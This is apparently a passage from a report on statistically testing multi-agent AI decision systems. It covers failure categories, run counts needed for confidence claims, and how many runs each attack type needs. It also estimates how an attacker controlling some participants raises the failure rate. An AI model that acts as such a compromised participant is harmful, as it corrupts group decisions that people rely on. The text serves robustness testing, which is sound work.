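|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
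| None before the deadline | No | – | – |

Combining these cases into one success rate would hide which problem needs fixing. Having code make the final decision from a common list would fix the second case. The third needs a rule that keeps the decision in range, and the fourth needs a different stopping rule or a fallback. The tester should also report out-of-range decisions as a share of completed decisions. If 90 of 100 runs time out and one of the other ten ends in an out-of-range decision, that is 1% of runs but 10% of completed decisions.

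The number of runs depends on the failure rate the company wants to rule out. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, so

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

If failures do occur, the same claim needs more runs:

| Claimed failure rate | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
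|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to permit, because continuing until the results look good enough would make the claim unreliable. For range failures, only completed decisions count towards N.

Most published tests are small by this standard. If 25 completed runs contain no invalid decision, the true rate of invalid decisions could be as high as about 11%. Several of Anand and Pappas's tests had ten successes in ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Repeating the same cases adds less information than testing new ones, and Gao's 40 runs for each model and type of message were eight cases run five times each.

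Each type of attack needs its own test runs. To claim with 95% confidence that ten different attacks each succeed less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 528 runs of each attack with no successes. The claim doesn't cover types of attack that weren't tested.

Aggregation is easier to test when a program does it, because a proof can cover every possible set of proposals with at most t faulty participants. The tester still has to check that the program implements the rule, but can do so on millions of made-up lists of proposals without calling a model. The tester can then use model runs to check whether t is large enough, by measuring how often honest participants miss the deadline or submit something the program can't read.

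Suppose each of seven participants independently fails in one of these ways 2% of the time, and the limit t is 2. Without an attacker, more than two fail in about 0.03% of decisions. If an attacker controls two participants, any failure among the other five exceeds the limit, which happens in 9.6% of decisions.
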